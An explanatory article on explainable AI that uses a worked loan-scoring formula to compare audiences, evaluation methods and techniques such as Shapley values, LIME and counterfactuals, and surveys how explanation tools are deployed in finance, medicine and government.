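# How explanations of deployed AI systems are tested and used

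## What an explanation of an AI decision is, and who asks for one

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, which payments to hold for checking and which patient to see first. An explanation of such a system is an account, for a particular person, of why the system produced an output or how it generally behaves. The field that studies these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. The name is fairly recent, but *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the work back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical program with its own explanation component.

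Take a small lender that scores loan applications with a formula. With money in thousands of euros, the formula is

score = 40 + income − 2 × debt + 4 × years in job

and the lender approves anyone who reaches the pass mark of 60. One applicant has an income of 30, debts of 12 and one year in her job. Her score is 40 + 30 − 24 + 4 = 50, and the lender refuses her. Income, debt and years in job are the model's features, the pieces of input data it uses. Machine learning models for credit can be vastly more complicated than this, but a formula this small has one advantage: anyone can check an explanation of it by hand.

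The formula gave the applicant a score of 50, and the lender refused her the loan because a manager had set the pass mark at 60. If the pass mark had been 50, she would have received the loan. Martens and colleagues distinguish an AI model, such as this formula, from an AI system, which also includes the business rules that turn a prediction into an action. An explanation that covers only the formula leaves out the manager's choice of pass mark.

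Not every system needs explaining. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give postal code sorting as an example of a system that people accept without explanations, either because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that it works. They argue that people need explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from a system, and so cannot test for all of it. The lender can measure how many of its borrowers default, but it cannot list in advance every way in which a score might be unfair, so people ask to see the reasons for a score and judge those.

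### Five people and one refusal

The engineer who maintains the model wants to know whether the formula should have produced a score of 50, and whether it behaves sensibly for other people. For example, the software may have counted one of the applicant's loans twice. With her true debts of 6, she would have scored 62 and passed, so the engineer would need to fix the error.

The reviewer is the employee who sees the score and makes or confirms the decision. He may have a few minutes with the file, and he wants to know whether to overrule the score. He would check the reasons against the payslip and bank statements. How much he can do with the reasons depends on his authority. In the loan scenario in *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), the staff who meet customers only pass the decision on, because more senior employees have already settled the logic behind it.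 A reviewer in that position can report a debt that was counted twice, but he cannot make an exception to the pass mark.

The applicant, as the person affected by the decision, may also ask for an explanation. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) lists questions that people put to AI systems, and two clearly apply to her. She can ask why she did not get the other result and how she could get it. Asking why can lead to contestation, which means challenging the decision as wrong and trying to have it overturned. Asking how leads to recourse, which means changing her circumstances to get a better decision next time.

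The applicant could also easily mistake an explanation of her score for a judgment of her finances. Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not creditworthy". An explanation of the formula answers only the first, because a model can predict well from features that merely accompany repayment. The formula adds four points for each year in a job, and it would do so whether long service makes people better at repaying or is just common among those who repay.

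The lender's risk officer is responsible for the model within the company, and to her this refusal is one case among thousands. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog about a model of mortgage default, sort explanations by what people ask. A customer asks about her own case, while a manager asks how the model works in general and how it differs from the simpler one it replaced. The hardest question is how the model will behave under conditions that were not in its data, such as whether a year in a job would still be worth four points if unemployment doubled next year. The risk officer uses the answers to approve the model, restrict it or withdraw it.

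The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019) compares what different people want from an explanation of a single lending decision. Borrowers mostly want a short summary of what drove their own result, accountable managers want a good deal more, and regulators want evidence that effective accountability is in place. A regulator looking at this refusal might ask whether awarding points for years in a job disadvantages young people, or parents who have just gone back to work. If it does, she would want to know who at the lender had noticed.

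Suppose the lender gave all five people the same explanation. The full formula would suit the engineer, but it might give the applicant more information than the lender wants her to have. Tomsett and colleagues note that lenders may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand too well, and Martens and colleagues list exposing a bank's private thresholds as one way an explanation can do harm. The formula also contains no record of the people it has turned away, which is what the regulator needs most. If everyone instead received the sentence "your debts are too high for your income", the applicant could act on it, although she would not learn how much debt is too much. The engineer could not use it to find a doubled loan, and the risk officer would learn nothing about other applicants. A thick file containing all of this would be too long for the reviewer, who has only a few minutes.

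Researchers divide the audiences differently. Tomsett and colleagues have six roles, including the earlier borrowers whose records trained the model and who may never hear of it. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) derives four audiences from legal requirements. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, also have four, and they describe what each group knows: engineers know models but little about lending, bankers know lending but little about models, and customers usually know little about either. For consumer credit, Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, set out separate requirements for each party. The exact number of groups matters little, and one person can hold two roles, as when an engineer audits her own model.

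Standards have begun to distinguish between the audiences for an explanation. A technical specification from the international standards body ISO (2025) starts from the objectives of different stakeholders. Most existing financial rules do not distinguish between audiences, according to *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025).

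### One decision or the whole model

Researchers call an explanation local if it gives the reasons for one output, such as this applicant's score of 50, and global if it describes how the model behaves across all applicants. A global explanation might be that a thousand euros of debt lowers any score twice as much as a thousand euros of income raises it. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who illustrate the distinction with a rejected loan, suggest that a person who needs a decision justified wants a local explanation and a person looking for bias wants a global one.

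Pérez-Cruz and colleagues assign global explanations to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to customers. That is a reasonable first guess, but it does not hold once somebody complains. A regulator who takes up this applicant's case needs the reasons for her score. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know how the lender treats other people, which an explanation of her own score cannot show.

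The lender's formula is an interpretable model, meaning its rules or weights are simple enough to serve as the explanation. Many models are too complex for this. The FCA article describes a mortgage model that combines the predictions of a large number of decision trees, and although a person can follow one tree, they can't follow the whole collection. For such a model the lender needs a post hoc explanation, which separate software computes after the fact. Two common kinds are Shapley values, which divide a score among the features, and counterfactual explanations, which give a change in the input that would have reversed the decision. Martens and colleagues see some irony in adding another complex layer to explain an opaque system. The added layer can also make errors.

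A model can be simple enough to read and still be hidden from the person it concerns. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) notes that credit models are black boxes to applicants either because they are complex or because they are proprietary. Our applicant could work through the formula by hand if the lender let her see it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that claims of interpretability need checking like any others. If the lender also applied a blacklist of postcodes after running the formula, the formula would be as readable as before but would no longer account for all the refusals.

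Writers define "explainability" and "interpretability" differently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model gave an output and "interpretability" for how it arrived there, and they note that the US standards institute NIST reverses the two. Jacovi and Goldberg treat the words as synonyms. It is safer to check how a given document uses them than to assume a meaning.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

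Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often confuse the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can convince people even when the model's output is wrong.

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant that it refused her because she has changed address too often, although its formula has no feature for addresses. She has moved three times in four years, so the explanation sounds plausible and she believes it. If she then stays in the same flat for two years, with the same job, income and debts, she will score 58 and the lender will refuse her again.

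A faithful explanation can also be hard to believe. Another applicant has an income of 20, debts of 25 and fifteen years in his job. He scores 70 and gets his loan. The faithful explanation is that his long service raised his score above the pass mark, although he owes more than he earns in a year. A banker would find that hard to believe as a reason for lending, but the risk officer should hear it.

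A faithful explanation accurately describes how the model reached its decision, but this doesn't guarantee that the facts it cites are true. If the software counted a loan twice, a faithful explanation of the refusal will give the applicant's debts as 12, because that is the number the formula used. A reviewer with the bank statements can then spot the mistake, which an explanation that obscured the figure would have hidden.

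Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation both plausible and unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with reasons, and believes those reasons produced the prediction. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not have needed the explanation. Checking an explanation against the loan formula takes a minute. For a complex model, researchers have to use proxies, which are indirect measurements that each rest on assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions drawn from these proxies can vary across tasks and models.

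Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. A yes-or-no answer is of little use because a post hoc explanation is an approximation, and a determined critic will nearly always find a case where it fails. For example, "Your debts are too high" might be a fair account of most of the lender's refusals but a bad one for applicants who owe nothing and earn very little.

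### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests of explanations by who takes part and what they do. Their scheme still influences how researchers classify these tests, as Stefanowski (2026) shows in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*.

At the most demanding level, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded, real users do the real task. The lender would give its own reviewers real applications, some with an explanation and some without, and count how often they catch a doubled debt or a wrongly refused applicant. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest comparing these results with how well reviewers do when a human colleague has written the reasons. Such trials are slow and expensive, but they directly test whether the explanations help reviewers catch errors.

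Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. The lender might recruit volunteers online, show them an explanation of the model and then a new applicant with an income of 35, debts of 10 and two years in the job, and ask whether the model will pass her. The right answer is yes, because the model gives her 63 points. Whether lending to her is wise doesn't matter, since the test measures how well people understand the model. In a variant, the volunteers are told that our applicant was refused and have to name a change that would reverse the decision, such as reducing the debts to 7. Researchers can also show people two explanations and ask which is better. By Jacovi and Goldberg's reasoning, this last test can measure only plausibility.

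Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. If the lender used a complex model and explained it with a simpler copy, a program could run both on ten thousand past applications and count how often they agree. It could also count the reasons in each explanation, on the theory that shorter explanations are easier to read. Doshi-Velez and Kim think these tests are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the measured quantity matters. Stefanowski reports that tests without people still dominate the literature. They are cheap and don't require recruiting loan officers.

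The level of the test limits what the lender can claim from it. If a copy of a model agrees with the original in ten thousand cases, that doesn't show that reviewers make better decisions. The success of online volunteers doesn't show it either, because they aren't doing a reviewer's job with a queue of files waiting.

But a trial with real users can also fail to detect false explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their results improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. A lender could see the same improvement among its reviewers and still be sending applicants reasons that played no part in the score.

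## Whether explanation tools keep pace with deployment

Suppose the small lender grows and buys two more AI systems, one that flags suspicious payments and one that answers customers' emails. Its explanations could fall behind in four ways. The lender may have no method for explaining the new systems. It may compute explanations that its engineers open but the reviewer and the applicant never see. It may give out explanations before anyone has tested whether they match the model or help the reader. Or it may keep using the method that suited the scoring formula, which does not suit the email system because that system works on text rather than on features such as income and debt.

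An organisation could measure all four. Most of the published figures are about coverage, and figures on testing are the hardest to find.

The best-known study of who receives explanations, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al., 2020), is now six years old. Based on interviews with people at around thirty organisations, it found that explanations mainly helped the engineers who built the models to debug them, and seldom reached the people the models affected. Most of the newer evidence comes from questionnaires and counts of public documents, which show what an organisation owns much better than they show who uses it.

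### Finance

The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), for which the Bank and the FCA surveyed 118 firms. Of these, 75% already used AI. Among the firms using AI, 81% used some method of explanation, and over half used three or more. The most common method was feature importance (72%), a general ranking of how much each feature matters to a model, followed by Shapley values (64%).

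The 81% is a share of firms, not of AI systems. The median firm reported nine uses of AI, and the median large international bank reported 49. A bank that computed Shapley values for its mortgage model and had no explanations for its other 48 systems would still count towards the 81%, so the share of systems with an explanation could be far lower.

It also doesn't need to be 100%, since not every system needs explaining. The firms rated 62% of their uses of AI as low in materiality, meaning they have little impact on customers or the firm, and only 16% as high. The share of high-materiality systems that come with an explanation would be more useful, but the published figures on materiality and explanation methods can't be combined to give it.

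The 2024 figures on explanation methods do not cover who reads the output, but the way firms use AI gives some indication. Only 2% of uses in 2024 involved fully autonomous decisions. The regulators repeated the survey in 2026, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the main results. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% used AI agents (systems that can carry out a task in several steps) to support decisions. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive steps such as approving an outcome for a customer. So an employee often reviews the system's output before it affects a customer and needs the reasons behind it, but it is unknown how many reviewers get them.

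There is little information on testing either. In 2024, 88% of firms using AI said they monitored their models using accuracy and similar measures, but a model can be accurate while the explanation of it is wrong. In 2026, 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. A firm that does not regularly review a system is probably not testing its explanations, though this is an inference from the figures.

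The 2024 figures on methods may also be out of date, because firms now run different models. In 2024, gradient boosting was the most common type, with 32% of uses. A gradient boosting model adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It typically takes a table of named features, as the loan formula does, so methods that give each feature a number suit it well. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that firms adapt to many tasks, made up 17% of uses in 2024. By the 2026 survey, as DIGIT reports, generative AI made up 56% of all reported systems.

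Those two percentages are not directly comparable, because foundation models and generative AI are overlapping categories, and the regulators warned that the surveys differed in scope and in the firms that answered. But the shift is too large for definitions alone to explain, and it is not confined to the UK. Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan's financial institutions use GenAI* (2026) covers a Bank of Japan survey in which most institutions called the technology usable but in need of improvement. If the lender has a language model read an applicant's bank statements and draft a note for the reviewer, the input is thousands of words, and the reviewer may learn very little from a Shapley value for each one. The popularity of Shapley values in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that firms can explain the systems they run now.

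Firms are also buying more of their important systems from outside suppliers. Third parties supplied 39% of reported systems in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms considered highly material, the share rose from 35% to 53%. In 2024, 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used and 46% said they only partly understood it, which the Bank of England attributed largely to third-party models. In the 2026 survey, only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Firms in that position have trouble explaining a decision because they would first have to get the explanation from the supplier.

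Firms reported all these numbers to the bodies that supervise them, so they had some reason to sound in control. Their admissions of partial understanding are therefore more believable than their claims of complete understanding, and the 81% of firms with an explanation method may include some that installed a software package and rarely use it.

### Medicine

In medicine, researchers can count products instead of asking companies, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. The consultancy IntuitionLabs reports that the September 2026 update has 1,614 entries and notes the FDA's caution that the list is not comprehensive. The FDA finds devices by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms.

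McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, reviewed the summaries of 104 products that help clinicians read medical images, all cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. They recorded whether each product gave the clinician anything beyond its prediction. Most did not. Triage devices, which flag urgent scans for earlier review, made up 59% of the products and offered no explanation.

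Products that provided explanations usually marked a location in the image, for example with a box or a heatmap. Five products described the finding in words (calling a lesion "round", for example), five gave a measurement, and one showed similar images from its training data. None provided a counterfactual explanation, which would involve changing the image slightly until the prediction flipped.

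Even this count is generous. A location shows the radiologist where the software flagged something, but not why. Marking the location is also a detection device's main job, so the count treats the same box as both the output and its explanation.

A missing explanation matters less for triage than for diagnosis, because a clinician still reads every scan and the flag only changes the order. The risk is that a clinician will treat an unflagged scan as clear. McNamara and colleagues mention that the FDA wrote to health care providers to remind them that triage software for a certain type of stroke is not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blocked vessel. Explaining why the software flagged some scans would not help a patient whose scan it did not flag.

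Who receives the explanation is clearer here than in finance. These devices give their output to a clinician, except for one type of product that reads scans without one. The study covered only what clinicians see, so it does not show what patients learn about the software's part in their care.

The type of model has also changed less. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that as of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model. Image analysis still dominates. Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that radiology products made up about 81% of the 211 devices in the July 2025 update. Researchers designed heatmaps for this kind of model. A hospital could still use a language model for work that does not need FDA authorisation, and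 that use would not appear on the FDA's list.

Medicine looks weakest in testing explanations. Four FDA researchers (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) write in *Evaluating Explainability* that the field lacks techniques for assessing the quality of explanations. They propose a scorecard with four criteria: consistency across similar images, plausibility (measured against what an expert would point to), faithfulness, and usefulness to the person doing the task.

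One test applied two heatmap methods to 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Lowering the simulated radiation dose or rotating the image changed the heatmaps noticeably, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. A manufacturer that checked only accuracy would have missed this. The test covers the first three criteria but not usefulness, the one that requires clinicians. Because it was small and used artificial images, it can't show how often heatmaps in real products change this way.

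An outsider may be unable to find out whether a manufacturer has run such tests, because the public summaries often omit much more basic facts. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. They found no study design for 323 devices and no information on the demographics of the people studied for 660. They found data from randomised trials for six devices and patient outcomes for three. Reporting is a little better for newer devices. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, the summaries for 15.5% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 included race or ethnicity. Fewer than a fifth included complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, which are the shares of sick and healthy patients, respectively, that a device classifies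 correctly.

An omission from a summary doesn't prove that the manufacturer skipped the work. Carey notes that the FDA leaves most of the information in an application out of what it publishes, so its reviewers may have seen tests that the public has not. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) hypothesize that even a summary full of technical and procedural detail can give outsiders few ways to assess a device, but they have not yet tested this.

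### Public administration

Some governments publish algorithm registers, which list and describe the automated tools that public bodies use. Each entry is at best a global explanation of a tool.

The UK's register follows a format called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, 53 of which public bodies had added in the previous twelve months. The register had 125 records by April 2026, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. By then, the government had published records for all the tools it had identified in its departments as of March 2025.

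That achievement leaves out the public bodies attached to departments, although the requirement covers them too, and any tool that a department failed to identify. The cut-off date also matters, since Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) records a minister telling Parliament in February 2026 that departments were deploying a growing number of AI tools. Without a full count of the tools in use, 125 records could cover most of them or only a small fraction. The number of records has caused confusion too. In November 2025 the same minister put it at "over 36", six months after the government's own blog had counted 59.

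He gave that figure in reply to a question about how public bodies can explain AI decisions to citizens when the model is proprietary. He answered, in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), that the records describe how a tool is used in decisions, what human oversight it has, its technical specification and its risks. If a public body used our lender's formula to award hardship loans, the applicant could learn from the record that the tool scores applications and that an official confirms the result, but not that her debts had lowered her score by 24 points.

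For its 2024 report *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer) took an inventory of AI at 70 government organisations rather than relying on what they had chosen to register. Members of parliament who questioned the government about the report cited a finding that only 5% of high-risk systems appeared in the public register. Ministries have since agreed to register at least all their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. The UK figures lack this kind of audit, which compares the register with the systems officials actually use.

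Most Australian federal agencies must publish a statement about their use of AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) summarises a study by University of Sydney researchers, who examined 110 statements and could find none for 30 other bodies that the policy might cover. Many agencies had made their statements hard to find or had put little meaningful information in them. Some statements technically complied with the rules but contained nothing useful to the public.

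The UK Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* lists a March 2026 evaluation of how well the UK's records increase public understanding and trust. The entry mentions insights for future reporting but gives no results. None of these registers and audits shows how many public systems have a method for explaining individual decisions, or whether the methods suit the models. Officials would have to collect this information from scratch.

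### The widest gap in each field

In finance, the widest gap is probably between the explanation methods firms use and the models they deploy. Most firms had explanation tools in 2024, but the most popular ones suit models with a fixed table of features, and more than half of the systems firms reported in 2026 used generative AI. Buying important systems from outside suppliers widens the gap, because the firm may not know enough about the model to choose a better method.

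In medicine, the lack of testing is a more serious problem than the lack of explanations, because a clinician may rely on an untested heatmap when making a diagnosis. The lack of explanations is better measured, with at least 59% of image-reading products offering none, but most of these are triage devices, where an explanation would change little.

In public administration, registers of AI systems can be too incomplete to show whether explanation tools are keeping pace with deployment. Where auditors compared a register with actual use, nearly all the high-risk systems were missing. An agency that hasn't listed its systems can hardly say which ones it can explain.

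These rankings depend partly on what people chose to count. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people who used explanations and found that the explanations were not shared beyond engineers, which a questionnaire about methods would not have revealed. The lender could truthfully report full coverage by computing Shapley values for every application, even if no reviewer or applicant ever saw them.

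## Choosing and computing an explanation

A lender that wants to explain why it refused a loan can download free software for most of the common methods. Choosing between them is harder, because they measure different things, and the same method can produce different reasons for the same refusal depending on how an engineer sets it up.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's score among the features. The baseline is the person or group the engineer compares the applicant with.

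Suppose the engineer picks the lender's average applicant, who has an income of 40, debts of 10 and six years in the job. The loan formula gives that person 84 points, 34 more than our applicant. The engineer then swaps in our applicant's values one at a time. Changing the income from 40 to 30 lowers the score by 10 points, changing the debts from 10 to 12 lowers it by 4, and changing the years from six to one lowers it by 20. These changes are the attributions, and they add up to the whole gap of −34. Her short time in the job is the main reason for her low score.

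The order of the swaps doesn't matter with this formula, but it does in most machine learning models. Suppose the lender added a 6-point penalty for anyone who earns less than 35 and has spent less than two years in the job. If the engineer swaps in her income first, the penalty applies when he swaps in her years, which then lowers the score by 26 points. If he swaps in her years first, the penalty applies when he swaps in her income, which lowers the score by 16 points instead of 10. A Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so income gets −13, years get −23 and debt still gets −4. They add up to −40, the difference between 84 and her new score of 44.

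Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the general formula for the Shapley value of feature i:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

In this formula, d is the number of features, and S is a group of features that already have the applicant's values. The sum runs over every group that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have her values and the rest come from the baseline. The last bracket is therefore the change in average output when feature i joins the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when i comes first or last, and 1/6 for each of the two groups that can precede i when i comes second.

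The number of possible groups grows from eight with three features to more than a million with twenty. A program called KernelSHAP therefore tries a random sample of groups and estimates the values by regression. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) puts KernelSHAP's default at 500 extra runs of the model for each explanation. TreeSHAP is a faster program that uses the structure of decision trees, so it works only on models built from them.

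Even that can be too slow for a company that has milliseconds to check a card payment. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a second network to predict the Shapley values in one step. The feature it ranked highest matched the top feature from a careful KernelSHAP calculation in 53% to 90% of cases, depending on the baseline, so a company that uses it will sometimes give its analysts the wrong main reason.

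### The choice of baseline

If the engineer instead compares our applicant with approved applicants of her own age, the main reason becomes her income. On average, those applicants have an income of 45, debts of 11 and two years in the job, which gives them 71 points. Her score is 21 points lower, and the attributions are −15 for income, −2 for debt and −4 for years in the job.

Both explanations are correct for the same formula. One year in the job is very short compared with all applicants but fairly normal at her age. Another engineer might leave the baseline at zero, meaning no income, no debts and no time in a job. That baseline scores 40, and the attributions become +30 for income, −24 for debt and +4 for years. Debt is then the only feature that counts against her. Each of the three reasonable-looking baselines makes a different feature the main reason.

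A lender could take advantage of this when the regulator asks whether the points for years in a job disadvantage young people. That feature lowers our applicant's score by 20 points when she is compared with the average applicant, but by only 4 when she is compared with people her own age, because most of them also have few years in a job. An explanation that used the second comparison would barely show the problem.

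Oliveira e Silva and colleagues sort baselines by what replaces a missing feature. A fixed baseline is a single set of values, such as zero or the average. It is quick to compute, but there is rarely a neutral set to choose.

A marginal baseline draws the missing values from real past applicants, without regard to the applicant's other features. For the loan formula, this gives the same attributions as using the average applicant, because the formula only multiplies and adds. For a model made of decision trees, the two baselines can give different attributions. Mixing values from different people can create impossible applicants. If the model also used age, the software might give a 20-year-old someone else's 25 years in the job and have the model score the result.

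A conditional baseline avoids this by drawing only on past applicants who resemble her in the features already filled in. However, it can give an attribution to a feature that the model never uses. The loan formula does not use age, but suppose applicants of her age score 62 on average. Learning her age would lower the expected score from 84 to 62, and age would receive part of the drop. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) cites earlier research that describes choosing between the two baselines as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". An engineer looking for a bug needs the marginal baseline, while a risk officer who suspects that years in a job are a proxy for age might learn more from the conditional one.

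A counterfactual baseline consists of cases with a different outcome, either real ones or an altered version of the applicant that would have passed. The comparison with approved applicants uses such a baseline, further restricted by age. In tests by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, filtering real cases by outcome concentrated the attributions on the fewest features, but these attributions also changed the most when the inputs changed slightly. These measurements don't show whether the choice of baseline matters to the analysts who read the results.

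The way data is encoded also affects the explanation. Patel took a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 and replaced each exact age with the midpoint of an age band, without changing the model. The prediction flipped for at most 5.8% of the 120 people tested. But for 45% to 94% of the 120, depending on the bands, the prediction stayed the same while the Shapley values changed by more than random sampling would normally cause. Banding had altered both the people's data and the baseline, so these changes were not KernelSHAP errors. The ranking of the features hardly changed, so banding is less of a problem for a lender that reports only the order of its reasons than for one that reports the numbers.

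### LIME and anchors

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces a complex model with a simple formula that is roughly right near one person. The software makes up thousands of applicants similar to ours, for example one with an income of 28 and debts of 13, and has the model score them all. It then finds the simple formula that fits those scores best, counting the applicants closest to her most. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, write this as choosing the formula g that minimises

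Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the model, z is a made-up applicant, π(z) is a weight that shrinks with distance from the real applicant, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

For the loan formula, LIME would return weights very close to 1 for income, −2 for debt and 4 for years. These weights are slopes, meaning they show how the score responds to a small change in a feature, and they would be the same for someone with thirty years in the job. To rank them, the engineer has to decide how many thousand euros are equivalent to a year. Patel measured each feature in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the feature varies among the people in the data.

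LIME makes up different applicants on each run, so its results vary. In Patel's tests, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than KernelSHAP. LIME's output is also easy to misread. While working on *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the researchers took LIME's weights from the wrong entry in its output, which reversed every sign. They caught the mistake and added a test that runs LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with a certain feature and checks that the feature's weight is positive. The lender could run the same test on its formula in a few minutes.

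An anchor is a rule that almost guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. The software adds conditions one at a time until the decision stays the same in, say, 95% of the cases that meet them. A possible anchor for our applicant is "income of 30 or less and no more than one year in the job". Anyone who meets both conditions scores at most 74 minus twice their debts, so the lender refuses everyone in this group who owes more than 7. The rule is an anchor if that includes at least 95% of the group.

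A reviewer can read such a rule in seconds and see which other applicants it covers. But our applicant would get her loan if she reduced her debts to 7, and this anchor doesn't include debt.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a label such as "tumour" would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a baseline image to the real one. If the baseline is black, the black parts of a scan receive no attribution, even if their darkness matters. Grad-CAM works from a late layer of the network and produces a coarser heatmap.

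All of these need access to the model's internal weights, which a hospital may not have if it bought its software from a supplier. The hospital could instead use LIME or KernelSHAP, which need only the ability to run the model. Both treat patches of the image as features and cover some of them up.

Like the boxes on medical scans, a saliency map marks a location without explaining why it matters. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows that, for one photograph of a dog, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Maps can still catch some errors. Rudin describes a network that used the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which indicated the type of equipment, and agrees that an explanation would have exposed this.

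### Counterfactual explanations

To produce a counterfactual explanation, the software searches for the smallest change that would change the decision. Our applicant needs ten more points to reach 60. She would get them with an income of 40, debts of 7, or 3.5 years in the job, or with a combination such as an income of 34 and debts of 9. Which of these changes is smallest depends on how the engineer weighs a thousand euros against a year of employment.

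This explanation depends on the pass mark, but the attributions do not. If the manager lowered the pass mark to 56, she would only need to reduce her debts to 9, but every Shapley value would stay the same. A counterfactual also needs no comparison group, and the lender can check it by running the altered application through the system. However, a counterfactual doesn't show how she compares with other applicants.

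Rudin does not think counterfactuals are sufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because what counts as a "minimal" change can differ between individuals and depend on facts outside the database. Paying off 5,000 euros might take one applicant a month and another five years, so the same counterfactual may help one more than the other.

### When methods disagree

Companies often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had often seen the explanations conflict. The interviewees expected the methods to agree on the top features, their order and their signs, but not on the raw numbers, because LIME's slopes and Shapley values are in different units. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against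 it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position in both. The explanation based on the average applicant and the one based on approved applicants of her own age have the same top two features, income and years, but in reverse order. For the top two features, their feature agreement is therefore 100% and their rank agreement is zero.

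They then compared six methods on several models. For a neural network trained on the records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On text, most pairs gave the same position to fewer than a tenth of the top words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when they used the same patches, but the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were almost unrelated. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either relied on a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

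More recently, Pratama and Tseng found the same problem on a dataset of 32,581 loan applications, where Shapley-value methods related to KernelSHAP were not interchangeable with LIME. Shapley values and LIME shared eight of their ten top features, but their rankings were only weakly related. Pratama and Tseng also worry that the attribution for income was positive for about half the applicants and negative for the rest. This is less alarming than it sounds, because with a baseline near the middle, income should help applicants who earn more than the baseline and hurt those who earn less.

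Some explanations disagree because the methods behind them measure different things. Rawal and colleagues applied two methods to a model's prediction that a 30-year-old woman had a low risk of diabetes. According to the Shapley values, her age raised the estimated risk, but according to their own method, Rule of Thumb, it lowered it. Shapley values measure how the output changes when someone alters a feature, while Rule of Thumb measures how much knowing the feature helps to predict the output. Both explanations could be right, as with the two baselines for the loan.

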